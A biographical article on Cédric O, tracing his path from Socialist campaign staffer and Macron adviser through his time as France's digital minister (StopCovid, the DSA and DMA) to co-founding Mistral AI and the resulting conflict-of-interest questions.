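# Cédric O: from Macron adviser and digital minister to Mistral AI co-founder

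## Education, Socialist politics, Safran and the Élysée, to 2019

Cédric O (his full surname is O), born in 1982, is a French entrepreneur and former politician. He advised President Emmanuel Macron, served as France's junior minister for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022, and in 2023 became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral AI, a French company that builds large language models. People discuss his career mainly because he negotiated European rules for technology companies and later owned part of one. When he testified to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, remarked that people do not speak in quite the same way for the state as for a company. O replied that his positions had not changed by one iota, according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

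### From HEC to the finance ministry

O comes from L'Arbresle, near Lyon. He attended the Lycée du Parc in Lyon and then HEC Paris, a leading French business school, where he graduated in 2006. Most of the dates that follow come from official biographies. The fullest is the OECD's *Cedric O*, a speaker's page from his time in government. A minister's own staff usually supply such texts, which are good sources for posts and years but much weaker evidence of what he achieved.

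Straight after HEC he joined the campaign of Dominique Strauss-Kahn, a former finance minister seeking the Socialist Party's nomination for the 2007 presidential election. Strauss-Kahn lost the party's 2006 primary to Ségolène Royal, who then lost the election to Nicolas Sarkozy. O, then 23, worked on the team with Benjamin Griveaux, Stanislas Guerini (another HEC graduate) and Ismaël Emelien, then 19, all of whom were around Macron ten years later. According to Wikipedia's *Ismaël Emelien*, Emelien did not finish his degree at Sciences Po, the Paris political-science school, until 2010.

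From 2007 to 2010 O was a communications manager at a small consulting and public communication firm. In July 2010 he returned to politics to work for Pierre Moscovici, a Socialist who later became a European commissioner. In 2011 Strauss-Kahn dropped out of contention for the next presidential election, and the Socialists chose François Hollande. O worked on Hollande's campaign alongside Moscovici. After Hollande won in 2012, Moscovici became minister for the economy and finance, and O worked at the ministry as an adviser until 2014.

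"Adviser" here means a member of a French minister's *cabinet*, or private office. The minister personally picks this small group, who work alongside the permanent civil service and normally leave when the minister does. Advisers prepare decisions, talk to the administration and outside interests, and pass on what the minister wants. They hold no elected office and are not members of the government. Working in a *cabinet* is a common route into French politics for people in their twenties and thirties, and O was 29 when he started at the finance ministry.

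### Safran, 2014 to 2017

O then left for industry and spent about three years at Safran, which makes aircraft and rocket engines. In 2014 and 2015 he ran its "factory of the future" initiative, a term used in French industry for bringing automation and digital tools into production. In 2016 and 2017 he was a head of production at the group's aircraft-engine company, in its Gennevilliers plant just outside Paris. The Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research, gives his title in the first job as deputy industrial director, which is broadly consistent with the OECD's account.

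Before 2017, O had worked in election campaigns, communications, a ministry and an engine factory, but never in a software company or a research laboratory. This matters a little for judging what he brought to digital policy. O counts Safran as relevant experience, and he told the 2026 inquiry that he had taken an interest in digital questions there too, but he didn't go into detail.

### En Marche and the campaign accounts

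Macron had also worked for Hollande as an adviser, and by 2016 he was economy minister. That April he launched En Marche, a political movement he described as neither left-wing nor right-wing. He held no elected office at the time. Laurent Mauduit reported in *The hidden address that exposes French economy minister's true colours*, an article for the news site Mediapart, that the movement's registered address was the private home of the director of a leading business think tank.

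A would-be candidate in that position needs people who have run a campaign, and the young members of Strauss-Kahn's team had, even if they had lost. They also came from the Socialist side but had no seats or party posts to protect. This probably largely explains why so many of them ended up at the centre of En Marche. Emelien co-founded the movement and, after the election, became Macron's special adviser for strategy, communication and speeches. Griveaux became one of its leading figures. Guerini later succeeded Christophe Castaner as leader of La République En Marche, the party that En Marche became. O, also a founding member of En Marche, took charge of its finances.

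He also sat on the executive board, though sources differ on when he joined. *Cédric O*, from the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body whose council O chaired in 2021 and 2022), places him on the board from the movement's creation, as does the OECD. Other accounts have him joining in November 2017. Both may be right, since the party installed a new leadership under Castaner that month and O could have kept his place.

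As treasurer of the 2017 presidential campaign, O was responsible for its accounts. The role is closely scrutinised in France, where the law caps a presidential candidate's spending and an official commission examines the accounts afterwards. He seems to have kept his job at the Gennevilliers plant for at least part of the campaign, since the OECD lists him there until some point in 2017 and the first round of voting took place that April.

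Hackers stole some of O's bookkeeping and made it public. From December 2016, Macron's staff received emails linking to fake login pages, at addresses such as onedrive-en-marche.fr, that captured any password entered. *The Macron Leaks Operation*, a 2019 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and IRSEM, a research institute of the French defence ministry, lists at least five people close to Macron whose accounts the attackers entered, including O. His account was on the movement's own domain, while the other four were personal Gmail accounts. The attackers published the stolen material on Friday 5 May 2017, hours before the legal pre-election ban on campaigning, which prevented Macron's team from responding in public.

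Two of the published archives came from O. One held about a gigabyte of his email and the other a set of accounting spreadsheets. The Atlantic Council study puts the number of spreadsheets at 32, while *The Macron leak that wasn’t*, a commentary published by the European Council on Foreign Relations soon after the election, puts it at 22. The commentary describes O as "Campaign Treasurer and advisor", which suggests that his part in the campaign went beyond the accounts.

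Neither analysis found evidence of wrongdoing by Macron in the material. According to ECFR, the contents were so dull that most people looking for a scandal gave up within days. Opponents still kept citing the emails for years, mainly over campaign financing, and Marlène Schiappa, a member of the government, replied in 2018 that the authorities had examined and certified the accounts. Schiappa was not a neutral source, but few campaign treasurers have had their working files put online for any opponent to read. *The Macron Leaks Operation* also reports that the hackers altered some of the documents before releasing them, which is a reason for caution about any damaging ones that circulate.

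### Adviser to the President and the Prime Minister

After Macron won the election, O joined his staff in May 2017 as adviser on the digital economy and state shareholdings, the stakes that the French state owns in companies. He worked for both the President's office at the Élysée and the office of the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe. In France the President sets the general direction and the Prime Minister runs the government's daily business, so a shared adviser deals with the same issues at both levels.

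May 2017 is a much better supported start date for this job than November 2017, which some accounts give. The OECD and GPAI both give May, as did the inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, who introduced O in 2026 as an adviser from May 2017 to March 2019. November is also the later of the two dates given for O's seat on the party's board, so someone may have confused the two. Paris Fintech Forum's *Cédric O*, a biography on the finance conference's website, gives his time as an adviser as two and a half years. That cannot be right, because he would have started in autumn 2016, before Macron was President.

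Accounts of O's time at the Élysée focus on technology and say little about shareholdings. The same conference biography says he initiated the Tech for Good and Choose France summits, and describes both as ways of promoting France to international investors. Tech for Good also brought the heads of large technology companies to meet Macron. The biography is the only source for the claim that O initiated the summits, and it gets his dates wrong, so the claim is open to some doubt.

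There is better evidence for his part in dealing with the companies. *France and Britain are embracing state control of the internet* (2019), an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, described him as "instrumental" in the President's effort to engage the large digital firms and noted that he had arranged meetings, including one between Macron and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. By the time he became a minister, O had also been inviting venture capitalists to Paris to persuade them that French start-ups were worth investing in.

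O told the inquiry in 2026 that the most important decision for French technology in Macron's two terms was the *prélèvement forfaitaire unique*, a flat-rate tax on income from capital that took effect in 2018, while he was an adviser. He did not say that he had designed it, but he counted himself among those who had worked on start-up finance. As evidence, he said that investment in French start-ups had risen from €2 billion in 2016 to about €15 billion in 2022, and that the number of French "unicorns" (private companies worth more than a billion dollars) had grown from two or three in 2017 to thirty-five.

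Chatelain asked how the tax had done this, and O did not really answer. He argued that private money goes where it expects a return, which is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the tax from everything else that happened in those years. O also said that fifteen or twenty years earlier, Europe had one euro of venture capital for every fifteen in the United States, and that by 2022 the ratio was one to three. French taxes do not apply in most of Europe, so this suggests a broader cause. The growth in French investment was large, but part of it was probably a European boom that France would have shared in anyway.

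Unfinished Live's *Cédric O*, the biography from a New York technology conference where he spoke, combines his years as an adviser and as a minister and describes him as "heading France's digital policies" for five years. Formally, that is wrong for the first two years, because an adviser cannot sign a decree or answer for the government in parliament. For most of that time, France's minister for digital affairs was Mounir Mahjoubi, who had run the digital side of Macron's campaign.

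In practice the line is less clear. A 2022 essay in the French review La Vie des idées argues that the President's staff stay out of sight so that he appears to master every subject, and that their work makes him a rival to his ministers in their own policy areas. If that is true of Macron's Élysée, an adviser who arranged the President's meetings with Facebook may well have had more say on some questions than the minister in charge of them, though this would be hard to prove because such advisers stay out of sight.

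On 31 March 2019, Macron appointed O Secretary of State for digital affairs, replacing Mahjoubi, who had resigned to prepare for the 2020 municipal elections. A Secretary of State is the most junior kind of French minister, below full ministers and ministers delegate, and normally works under one or more full ministers. O worked under Bruno Le Maire, the economy and finance minister, and Gérald Darmanin, the minister in charge of the public accounts.

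The number of advisers a member of the government could have depended on rank. A decree of May 2017, which the government summarised in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, allowed ten for a full minister, eight for a minister delegate and five for a Secretary of State, plus one each to follow the progress of reforms. The Prime Minister had to check that these limits were met before the advisers' names appeared in the official gazette. As a Secretary of State, O therefore had a handful of advisers of his own. He also had to defend a policy in public, whereas on the President's staff he had arranged other people's meetings.

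## Secretary of State for digital affairs, 2019 to 2022

O held the post for just over three years, with a twenty-day gap. His first term ran from 31 March 2019 to 6 July 2020, when a new government under Jean Castex replaced Philippe's. He returned on 26 July as Secretary of State for the digital transition and electronic communications, and stayed until 20 May 2022. Le Maire remained one of his two senior ministers, and Jacqueline Gourault, the minister for territorial cohesion and relations with local authorities, replaced Darmanin as the other.

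In his first term, according to GPAI, O's priorities were the digital economy, regulation and digital inclusion (helping people who cannot use a computer or the internet). His second term added "electronic communications", meaning telecoms, from telephone networks to their everyday use. This put him in charge of 5G just as the state finished auctioning the main frequencies for it. The Prime Minister authorised equipment case by case after a check by ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and France did not ban the Chinese supplier Huawei. O explained this policy to MPs at a hearing on 22 October 2020, reproduced in *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne* (Warsmann and Latombe, 2021). He gave the example that an antenna beside the Île Longue naval base is more sensitive than the same antenna in the countryside.

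His remit still left out large parts of digital policy. Another minister, Amélie de Montchalin, ran the digital transformation of the state, and the education minister decided how much coding schools taught. When Latombe asked whether France needed a full digital ministry, O said he was not the best person to answer.

### The StopCovid app

O's best-known project as a minister was StopCovid, a contact-tracing app that few people used. In March 2020 epidemiologists at Oxford concluded that the usual way of warning contacts, which took about three days, was too slow to stop the virus. An app could warn them at once. O asked Aymeril Hoang, a digital specialist, to look into the idea as a volunteer. A team then formed around Inria, the national computing research institute, and companies such as Orange and Capgemini worked on the app for free.

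The design relied on a central server run by the state. As the health ministry's Direction générale de la santé describes it in its *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2023), the server gave each user temporary pseudonyms. When two users came close, their phones exchanged pseudonyms over Bluetooth, and each phone stored the ones it received. A user who tested positive could send that list to the server, which used distance and duration to work out which contacts were at risk. At first, these were people who had been within one metre of the user for at least fifteen minutes. Every app checked with the server at intervals and warned its user if the risk attached to their pseudonyms had passed a threshold.

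On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google announced a decentralised system. It sent the pseudonyms of infected users to all the other phones, and each phone looked for matches itself, so no central server held a list of who had met whom. The French government's *Projet StopCovid* (2020), a press kit published twelve days before the French app's launch, gives two reasons for refusing this system: a medical diagnosis, even an encrypted one, would circulate on every phone, and the state, not a foreign company, should define the method for deciding who was at risk. Critics replied that data is safer on a phone than on a government server, an argument that *Sovereignty in the Digital and Contact Tracing Apps* summarises. Each design has a real weakness, and the choice depends largely on whether one worries more about the state or about other users. O's editorial in the press kit did not help the government's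 case. It called the app anonymous, but a footnote said the data were only pseudonymised, which is a weaker promise because someone with the right information can sometimes trace a pseudonym back to a person.

The choice caused a practical problem on iPhones, which normally block an app's access to Bluetooth unless the user has the app open. A tracing app is not much use if it works only while open. France wanted Apple to lift the restriction for StopCovid, but Apple would not. On 5 May 2020 O complained on television that Apple could have helped and had "not wished to do so". *France accuses Apple of refusing help with 'StopCovid' app* (Kar-Gupta and Rose, 2020) reported this as an accusation that the company was undermining the fight against the virus.

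9to5Mac's *France issues misleading statement that Apple refuses to help with contact tracing* pointed out that France had turned down the Apple-Google system only the day before. The objection seems fair, since Apple had refused one particular change while offering an alternative, and O mentioned only the refusal. There was also a technical reason for the restriction. In *StopCovid, une efficacité sous conditions*, the researcher Anne Canteaut told Le Quotidien du Médecin that free access to Bluetooth would open security holes, and that both Apple's and Google's systems suit decentralised tracing much better than the French kind.

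O had a better case about who was in charge. Hoang (2023), in *StopCovid ou encore ?*, recalls that Apple and Google gave health authorities thirty minutes' notice before announcing a system that replaced the one European researchers were building. Buesching, Steininger and Veit (2022), in *Governing digital crisis responses*, conclude that the two companies ended Europe's contest over standards by limiting what outside developers could do. Hoang's claim that France alone refused to go along is slightly exaggerated, because Hungary also had a Bluetooth app outside the Apple-Google system.

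StopCovid came out on 2 June 2020. Three weeks later O announced the first results, which Bloomberg reported in *France's Virus App Has a Slow Start, With Just 14 Notifications*. People had downloaded the app 1.9 million times, 68 users had reported an infection, and 14 had received a warning. Medical Xpress (2020) adds that 460,000 people had already removed it, and that Germany's app had 10 million downloads. O said the virus was circulating less, which was true that June and helps explain the 14 warnings, but not the gap with Germany. He attributed that gap to something other than the app itself.

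By October the app had 2.8 million registrations. Macron acknowledged the failure on television and announced a replacement, according to Echo du Mardi's *Applications de traçage* (2020). TousAntiCovid came out on 22 October, the day of O's hearing on digital sovereignty. It kept the central server but gave people other reasons to install it, producing the certificates they needed to leave home during lockdown and, from 2021, storing the health pass that let them into restaurants. The Direction générale de la santé, in its *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2022), counted 36.6 million registrations between the relaunch and 1 January 2022. In a survey of 54,466 users, the pass was the main reason for installing the app, and contact tracing came fourth.

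The relaunch succeeded in getting people to download the app, but it was much less clear that it worked for tracing contacts. In December 2021, only 2.6% of the users who reported a positive test had received a warning in the previous two weeks. The directorate calls this a minimum, since many infected users never reported their test. The app had warned more than 4.3 million people by the time the government switched tracing off in January 2023, but nobody knows how many of them stayed at home because of the warning.

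Albouy-Llaty, Martin and colleagues (2021) were members of the independent committee that oversaw France's epidemic data systems. In *Positioning Digital Tracing Applications in the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, they blamed StopCovid's results on an unattractive app with little health information, privacy fears, Bluetooth problems and incompatibility with older phones. O also complained about Bluetooth, but it can't have been the main cause of the low take-up. Italy used the Apple-Google system and reached only 13% of its population, against 19% in Germany and 45% in Finland. The French app, with its central server, reached about 20% by March 2021, once people had a use for it. By refusing the Apple-Google system, France probably missed some warnings in 2020 but didn't lose many users.

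### Platform rules: the DSA and DMA

The dispute with Apple was partly about who sets the rules on a smartphone, and O soon took that question to the European level. In October 2020, he and his Dutch counterpart, Mona Keijzer, called for an EU watchdog for the largest technology companies. The watchdog could stop a platform from blocking access to its services without an objective reason.

He gave MPs a fuller version a week later. He argued that some platforms had become essential infrastructure, like water or telephone networks, and needed special rules in advance instead of competition cases years afterwards. He said a European supervisor should be able to make them open up to rivals' services. He wanted to keep the option of breaking companies up as a last resort, but thought it would take twenty years of litigation and might not work. He also wanted to prevent mergers like Facebook's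 purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

Regulating content was harder. The hearing took place six days after a terrorist murdered Samuel Paty, a teacher who had been targeted by an online campaign. O wanted the law to require large social networks to employ enough moderators. Each country would still define illegal content for itself, because attitudes to free speech differ so much across Europe. He was angriest about online marketplaces. He told Warsmann and Latombe's mission that someone could buy a toy that blew up in their child's face and the site would owe them nothing.

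The European Commission proposed the DSA and the DMA that December. The final laws gave France much of what O had asked for. The DMA sets rules in advance for "gatekeeper" platforms and allows the Commission to order a break-up if a company keeps breaking them. The DSA makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, and leaves the definition of illegal content mostly to national law. There is no new watchdog, though, since the Commission itself supervises the biggest companies. Marketplaces have to check who their sellers are, but like other hosts, they are still not liable for illegal items they don't know about. The DMA also requires gatekeepers to give other developers access to phone functions, with exceptions for security. Hoang sees the two laws as partly restoring the balance that public authorities had lost in 2020.

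In 2026, when Chatelain mentioned the DSA, O told her that he was the one who had negotiated it, and then that he had closed the talks on both the DSA and the DMA in Brussels. The dates support the second claim. Negotiators reached political agreement on the DMA on 24 March 2022 and on the DSA on 23 April 2022. On both dates, O was in office and France held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, which negotiates with the European Parliament on behalf of the member states.

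The first statement is overstated. The governments had settled their common position on both laws in November 2021, when Slovenia held the presidency, and Parliament and the Commission had their own negotiators. The laws were formally adopted after O had left office. It is fair to say that he pushed for them early and led the governments' side at the end.

### Start-ups, the cloud and the flat tax

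O told MPs in 2020 that regulation mattered less to digital sovereignty than having European companies big enough to compete. Without such companies, he said, sovereignty was an illusion. By his figures, American companies invested $40 billion a year in AI and a similar sum in cloud computing (renting out computing power and storage over the internet), while European companies invested no more than €4 billion. He did not think the state should pick which firms to back, because a French food-delivery company might end up with tens of billions to spend on technology, as Facebook had after starting as a social network.

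Start-up policy mostly meant making it easier to raise money. In March 2020, during the first lockdown, Cédric O announced about €4 billion of emergency support for start-ups, largely state-guaranteed loans and early payment of tax credits. The government also subsidised established companies, including the computing group Atos.

O said that France had lost the first two sets in cloud computing but not the match. The Health Data Hub, a state platform for research on medical records, shows how far behind France was. The government consulted nineteen companies and, according to O, only Microsoft met the technical requirements in early 2019. He defended the choice by arguing that the platform would not have been ready for the pandemic if the government had waited for a French supplier. But he accepted that American law might give American courts access to the data, and promised to move the platform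 to European infrastructure in the coming months or years. It was still on Microsoft's servers when he left office.

The national cloud strategy of May 2021, which he presented with Le Maire and Montchalin, was meant to get around this problem. It created a "trusted cloud" label for services that met ANSSI's security standard and were owned and run by European companies, out of reach of American law. Those companies could sell American software under licence. Orange and Capgemini soon announced a venture of this kind with Microsoft, and Thales one with Google. This was a reasonable way to protect sensitive data quickly, but it meant accepting that the underlying technology would remain American for some time.

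Chatelain made a similar point about start-ups in May 2026. O had cited growth in start-up investment and the number of unicorns as proof that policy had worked. She replied that Doctolib, the medical-appointments company he kept mentioning, seemed to depend heavily on American services, and that the flat tax had done little for sovereignty if it ended up funding AWS, Amazon's cloud business. O answered, according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript, that he would still rather book a doctor through Doctolib on Amazon's servers than through Google, and that nobody makes up forty years of delay in five years or even ten.

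I think they were measuring different things, and O half conceded hers.

A country can have many valuable companies and still rent its servers from abroad. When he was asked for a European service company that had gone on to build infrastructure, he named Criteo, an advertising firm with a strong AI team, and then Mistral, which Chatelain said was probably one of the only ones. He said Europe had covered only 10% of the distance, and feared that AI had widened the gap again since 2022.

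O's claim about the tax is weaker. He called its effect on French technology "monstrous", meaning enormous. But in October 2020, almost three years after the tax took effect, he put investment in French start-ups at €5 billion a year. Most of the rise to his figure of €15 billion for 2022 therefore came in 2021 and 2022, during the wider boom, when interest rates had been very low. The accounting firm EY counted €13.5 billion in 2022 and only €8.3 billion in 2023. The tax rate was the same throughout, so something else must explain much of the swing.

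In 2021 an evaluation committee hosted by France Stratégie, a government policy institute, reported that dividends had risen sharply after the reform, but it found no sign that the companies concerned had invested more. Start-ups rarely pay dividends, so this doesn't show whether the reform helped them, and a lower tax on gains does make it more attractive to found or back a company. But only individuals pay the flat tax, while much venture capital comes from institutions and foreign funds. The tax may well have helped, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause.

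### Artificial intelligence

O talked about AI mainly as an industry in which France was falling behind. In October 2019 he told Le Monde that France needed to experiment with facial recognition so that its manufacturers could improve, though he wanted public debate and supervision. A year later he told MPs that Europe had lost the contest in consumer AI for a long time to come, because American and Chinese companies had so much more personal data. He saw better chances in health, transport, energy and other fields where French companies had expertise and data. In November 2021 he helped present the second phase of the national AI strategy, worth about €2.2 billion in public and private money, with much of the effort going into training.

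Cédric O said in 2020 that social networks carry too much material for people to check, so algorithms would have to make many of the decisions about what to remove. He saw risks in this, because it raised questions about how transparent the algorithms were and who was accountable for them. He also liked an MP's suggestion that platforms should ask users to think again before posting something violent or abusive.

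O chaired GPAI's council, but we can infer little about his views from that. The partnership studied responsible AI but had no power to make rules, and its biography of O lists the title but doesn't describe anything he did as chair.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, while O was in office. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, with strict duties for areas such as recruitment and education. O gave his clearest verdict on it in 2026, when he told the inquiry that the original version was very balanced. This is weak evidence of what he thought in 2021, because he was speaking from memory and had since founded AI companies. But it fits what he said in 2020, when he wanted strict rules for very large platforms and dangerous products, and worried that Europe would regulate without building anything. In May 2022, shortly before he left, the French presidency circulated draft wording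 that put some duties on general-purpose AI. The draft doesn't show that O personally supported those duties, because a presidency's job is to find compromises between governments.

In early March 2022, about a month before the presidential election, O announced that he was leaving politics. He stayed on for the final negotiations over the DMA and the DSA, and left office with the rest of Castex's government in May.

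## Leaving government and co-founding Mistral AI, 2022 to 2024

On 16 May 2022, four days before his term ended, O wrote to the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), the French public-ethics authority, about his next job. For three years after leaving office, former ministers need a ruling from the HATVP before doing paid work in a company, including their own.

### How the HATVP decides

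The authority first applies a test from criminal law. Article 432-13 of the penal code makes it an offence for an ex-minister to work for, advise or invest in a private company that they dealt with in office during the previous three years. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. An ex-minister has "dealt with" a company if they supervised it, signed a contract with it, or proposed a decision about its operations. Giving an opinion on such a contract or decision also counts. The ban extends to any firm that shares at least 30% of its capital with the company or has an exclusive contract with it, so that ex-ministers can't avoid the ban by joining a sister company.

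Only a court can decide whether someone has committed the offence. The HATVP assesses the risk of a conviction and tries to protect both the ex-minister and the administration. It doesn't have to suspect a favour, so a minister who supported a company for excellent reasons can still be unable to work there.

The second test is a broader ethical one, in which the authority asks whether the job would harm the dignity of the minister's old office or the independence and impartiality of the administration. The usual worry is that an ex-minister will contact former colleagues on behalf of a client.

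The HATVP can approve a job, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. Its president, Jean Maïa, told MPs in February 2026 that it blocks fewer than 10% of moves and attaches conditions to 75%, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026). His figures include civil servants and ministerial advisers, so they don't show how often the HATVP refuses ex-ministers.

### Yes to a consulting company, no to Atos

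O asked the HATVP about three plans. Two were unpaid seats on the boards of France Asie, a foundation that was still being set up, and SISTA, an association. The HATVP only rules on paid work, so it did not rule on the board seats. The third plan was a consulting company of his own.

The authority approved the company in HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022). It reasoned that O could not have supervised a business that did not exist yet. The risk lay in the clients he might take on and the companies he might buy into, especially digital ones. It therefore set four conditions:

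- O could not work for, advise or invest in any private company that he had dealt with as a minister, in the Article 432-13 sense, during the previous three years. This had no fixed end date, but since he left office on 20 May 2022 it could not catch anything after 20 May 2025.
- He could not do any work for the ministry in charge of the public accounts until 6 July 2023, or for the ministries in charge of the economy, finance, local authorities and digital affairs until 20 May 2025.
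- He could not approach those ministries, whether to lobby or for any other reason, until the same dates.
- He could not approach serving ministers who had been in government with him. The same went for people still in public posts who had worked in his private office, or in those of the ministers for the economy and finance, the public accounts and local authorities, while he was a minister. This ended, person by person, three years after they had stopped working together.

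The earlier date for the public accounts ministry reflects O's two terms, since he answered to that minister only in the first.

Two further paragraphs became important once he joined Mistral. In the first, the HATVP suggested, without requiring it, that O consult it before taking any client or stake in the digital sector during his first three years out of office. In the second, it limited its approval to the activity he had described and required him to return to it before starting any new professional activity of the kind it reviews.

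O founded the company Nopeunteo in July 2022 and was its sole shareholder, according to *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*, an article on the French news site Electron Libre.

In October he asked the HATVP about joining the board of Atos, the computing group, and this time it refused. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) lists the subsidies the state awarded Atos while O was a minister. In January 2021 the group received money for its quantum computing programme and for a partnership with Pasqal, a quantum start-up. It received more that July under the 5G strategy, and in November under the plan to support the French cloud industry.

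O's department had made proposals and given opinions on this funding. Evidence O supplied showed that his private office had represented the economy ministry at meetings between ministries about it. The HATVP saw a "substantial risk" of the criminal offence and did not go on to the second test. It did not accuse O of having favoured Atos, and did not need to show that he had in order to find this risk.

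### Founding Mistral

The idea for Mistral AI came from Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the French health insurer Alan. He began talking to computer scientists and investors in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because he feared that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet. Fortune reported in a January 2025 profile that he gave the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page proposal for a non-profit AI body backed by the French state.

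The plan changed when Samuelian-Werve teamed up with three researchers, Arthur Mensch from Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta. They dropped the non-profit and founded Mistral as a company in April 2023, with Mensch as chief executive. Samuelian-Werve and Charles Gorintin, his co-founder at Alan, became advisers and shareholders alongside O. Alan also took shares and rented Mistral its office.

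O's part in the talks is much less clear. Samuelian-Werve takes credit for bringing in a "large majority" of Mistral's backers, and investors interviewed for the profile agree that he was central. The profile mentions O only as a shareholder. O had no background in AI research, but he knew how governments write technology rules, and he handled public affairs at Mistral, dealing with governments and regulators. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the 2026 parliamentary inquiry, told the hearing that O held his shares through Nopeunteo and advised Mistral until February 2024. O did not correct him, according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript.

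Accounts differ on whether O was a co-founder, and many leave him out. École polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025) and Bloomberg's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025) name only Mensch, Lample and Lacroix. The Prairie Institute calls O a "non-executive co-founder", and Sifted's *Mistral cofounder and former tech minister Cédric O nearing €10m seed deal* (2024) calls him an "advisory cofounder". Samuelian-Werve has a similar title.

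These descriptions are compatible. The three scientists built the models and ran the company. O was there at the start, owned shares and gave advice, but he had no management post. He was a co-founder in that sense, though the word can wrongly suggest that he helped invent the technology.

### What he owned and what it was worth

According to some press reports, O paid €176 for his shares, but that figure and the size of his stake remain unconfirmed. Such a low price would be normal for a founder. A new company has no product or revenue, so its founders usually buy their shares at face value, often for a fraction of a cent each, and outside investors put in larger sums later. If O did pay €176, Mistral gave him founders' terms in return for his advice and contacts, and he contributed almost no cash. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim in Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual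 Investment in Mistral AI* that O "helped finance the start-up".

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote in March 2024 that O's shares had "reportedly earned him" €23 million, the best-known figure for the value of his stake. "Earned" is probably the wrong word. An investment round prices all of a company's shares, but existing owners get no money unless they sell, and there is no good evidence that O had sold any.

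Mistral was valued at about €240 million in its first funding round in June 2023 and about €2 billion in its second that December. If the €23 million is based on the December valuation, O would have held slightly more than 1% of the company. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that each of the three scientists still held at least 8% after later investors had diluted their stakes, so O's share would have been small for a member of the founding team.

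Mistral's valuation rose about tenfold between December 2023 and September 2026. It was €5.8 billion in 2024, according to Fortune, and €11.7 billion in September 2025, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). By September 2026 it had reached about €21 billion, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. O's percentage will have shrunk as new investors came in, and he may have sold shares. But if the €23 million figure was about right and he kept all his shares, his stake was probably worth well over €100 million by September 2026.

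### The conflict-of-interest dispute

O's position under the criminal-law test was much stronger at Mistral than it would have been at Atos. Mistral was founded eleven months after he left office, so he could not have supervised it, signed a contract with it or given an opinion on its subsidies. The HATVP had applied the same reasoning to his own consulting company. Article 432-13 also concerns a minister's dealings with particular companies, so O's work on general rules for the technology industry would not normally count. He would still be at risk if Mistral were closely enough linked to an older company he had dealt with, but there is no sign of such a link.

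In June 2022, the HATVP forbade O to own shares in companies he had dealt with as a minister, and only suggested that he ask before buying shares in other digital firms. Corporate Europe Observatory wrongly wrote that the HATVP had forbidden him to own shares in technology companies, a mistake that often appears in accounts of the story.

His critics' better argument is about influence. *Portes tournantes*, a report by the French watchdog Observatoire des multinationales on moves between government and business, uses O as an example. It argues that a company that hires a former minister gains knowledge of the rules, contacts and access to decision-makers, which charities and small firms can rarely afford. In its sample of 528 moves between January 2022 and January 2025, 71% of the people who left the public sector went into lobbying. The sample over-represents visible cases because it was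 drawn from a political newsletter and published HATVP opinions. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage, and it applies to Mistral whether or not the company existed in 2022.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reported that Mistral had opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023, with O in charge of EU relations. The HATVP's conditions name French ministries, ministers and their staff, but not the European Commission or the European Parliament, so they did not prevent him from lobbying either institution, including on the AI Act.

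The distinction makes some sense, because the second test exists to protect the ex-minister's former administration, but it is also rather artificial. EU governments negotiate laws with the Parliament, and the economy and digital ministries helped to set the French position on AI. O could make Mistral's case to a Commission official, but until May 2025 he could not make it to Bruno Le Maire, his former senior minister, who stayed at the economy ministry until September 2024.

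The conditions do not cover Macron, because the French President is not legally a member of the government and they do not mention him or his staff. Corporate Europe Observatory described O as having Macron's ear, which matters more if the President was one of the few people at the top of the French state whom O could still approach. Being close to Macron does not prove that O lobbied him.

The other main complaint concerns a committee that the Prime Minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up in September 2023 to advise the government on generative AI. O was a member while he was advising Mistral, and Mensch was a member too. Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes also had people on it. Some senators criticised O's conflict of interest. The committee's many recommendations, made in March 2024, included a €10 billion fund to support French AI and help the rest of the economy adopt it. O had left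 his advisory role by then, but he was still a shareholder in the most prominent French company that might benefit.

It is unclear whether O's seat on the committee broke the 2022 conditions. He was not allowed to approach Borne, because she had been a minister throughout his time in office. But she created the committee, and accepting an invitation to advise a government is not obviously the same as approaching it. The membership was public and other companies had seats, which makes the arrangement less worrying than private lobbying would have been. Still, two of the people advising the state on how to support AI had a financial interest in the same start-up. The government could have avoided that by appointing Mensch but not O, since Mensch's interest was clear from his job title.

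Bpifrance, the state investment bank, also put public money into Mistral. It took part in both 2023 funding rounds and would not disclose how much it had invested. Electron Libre objected to this secrecy because O was a shareholder. The objection is reasonable, but it is a complaint about Bpifrance. There is no evidence that O played any part in the bank's decision, and large American funds also invested in Mistral.

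### What the HATVP did about Mistral

It is unclear whether O consulted the HATVP before joining Mistral, and debatable whether he had to. He could argue that Mistral was only a client of Nopeunteo and an investment by it, both of which the June 2022 ruling had foreseen. In that case only the suggestion applied. But founding an AI company involves much more than taking on a client, and the ruling required a new request for any new professional activity. HATVP's *relative à la mobilité professionnelle de Monsieur Cédric O* (2024) shows that O took professional plans to the authority on 15 June 2024, more than a year after Mistral's founding.

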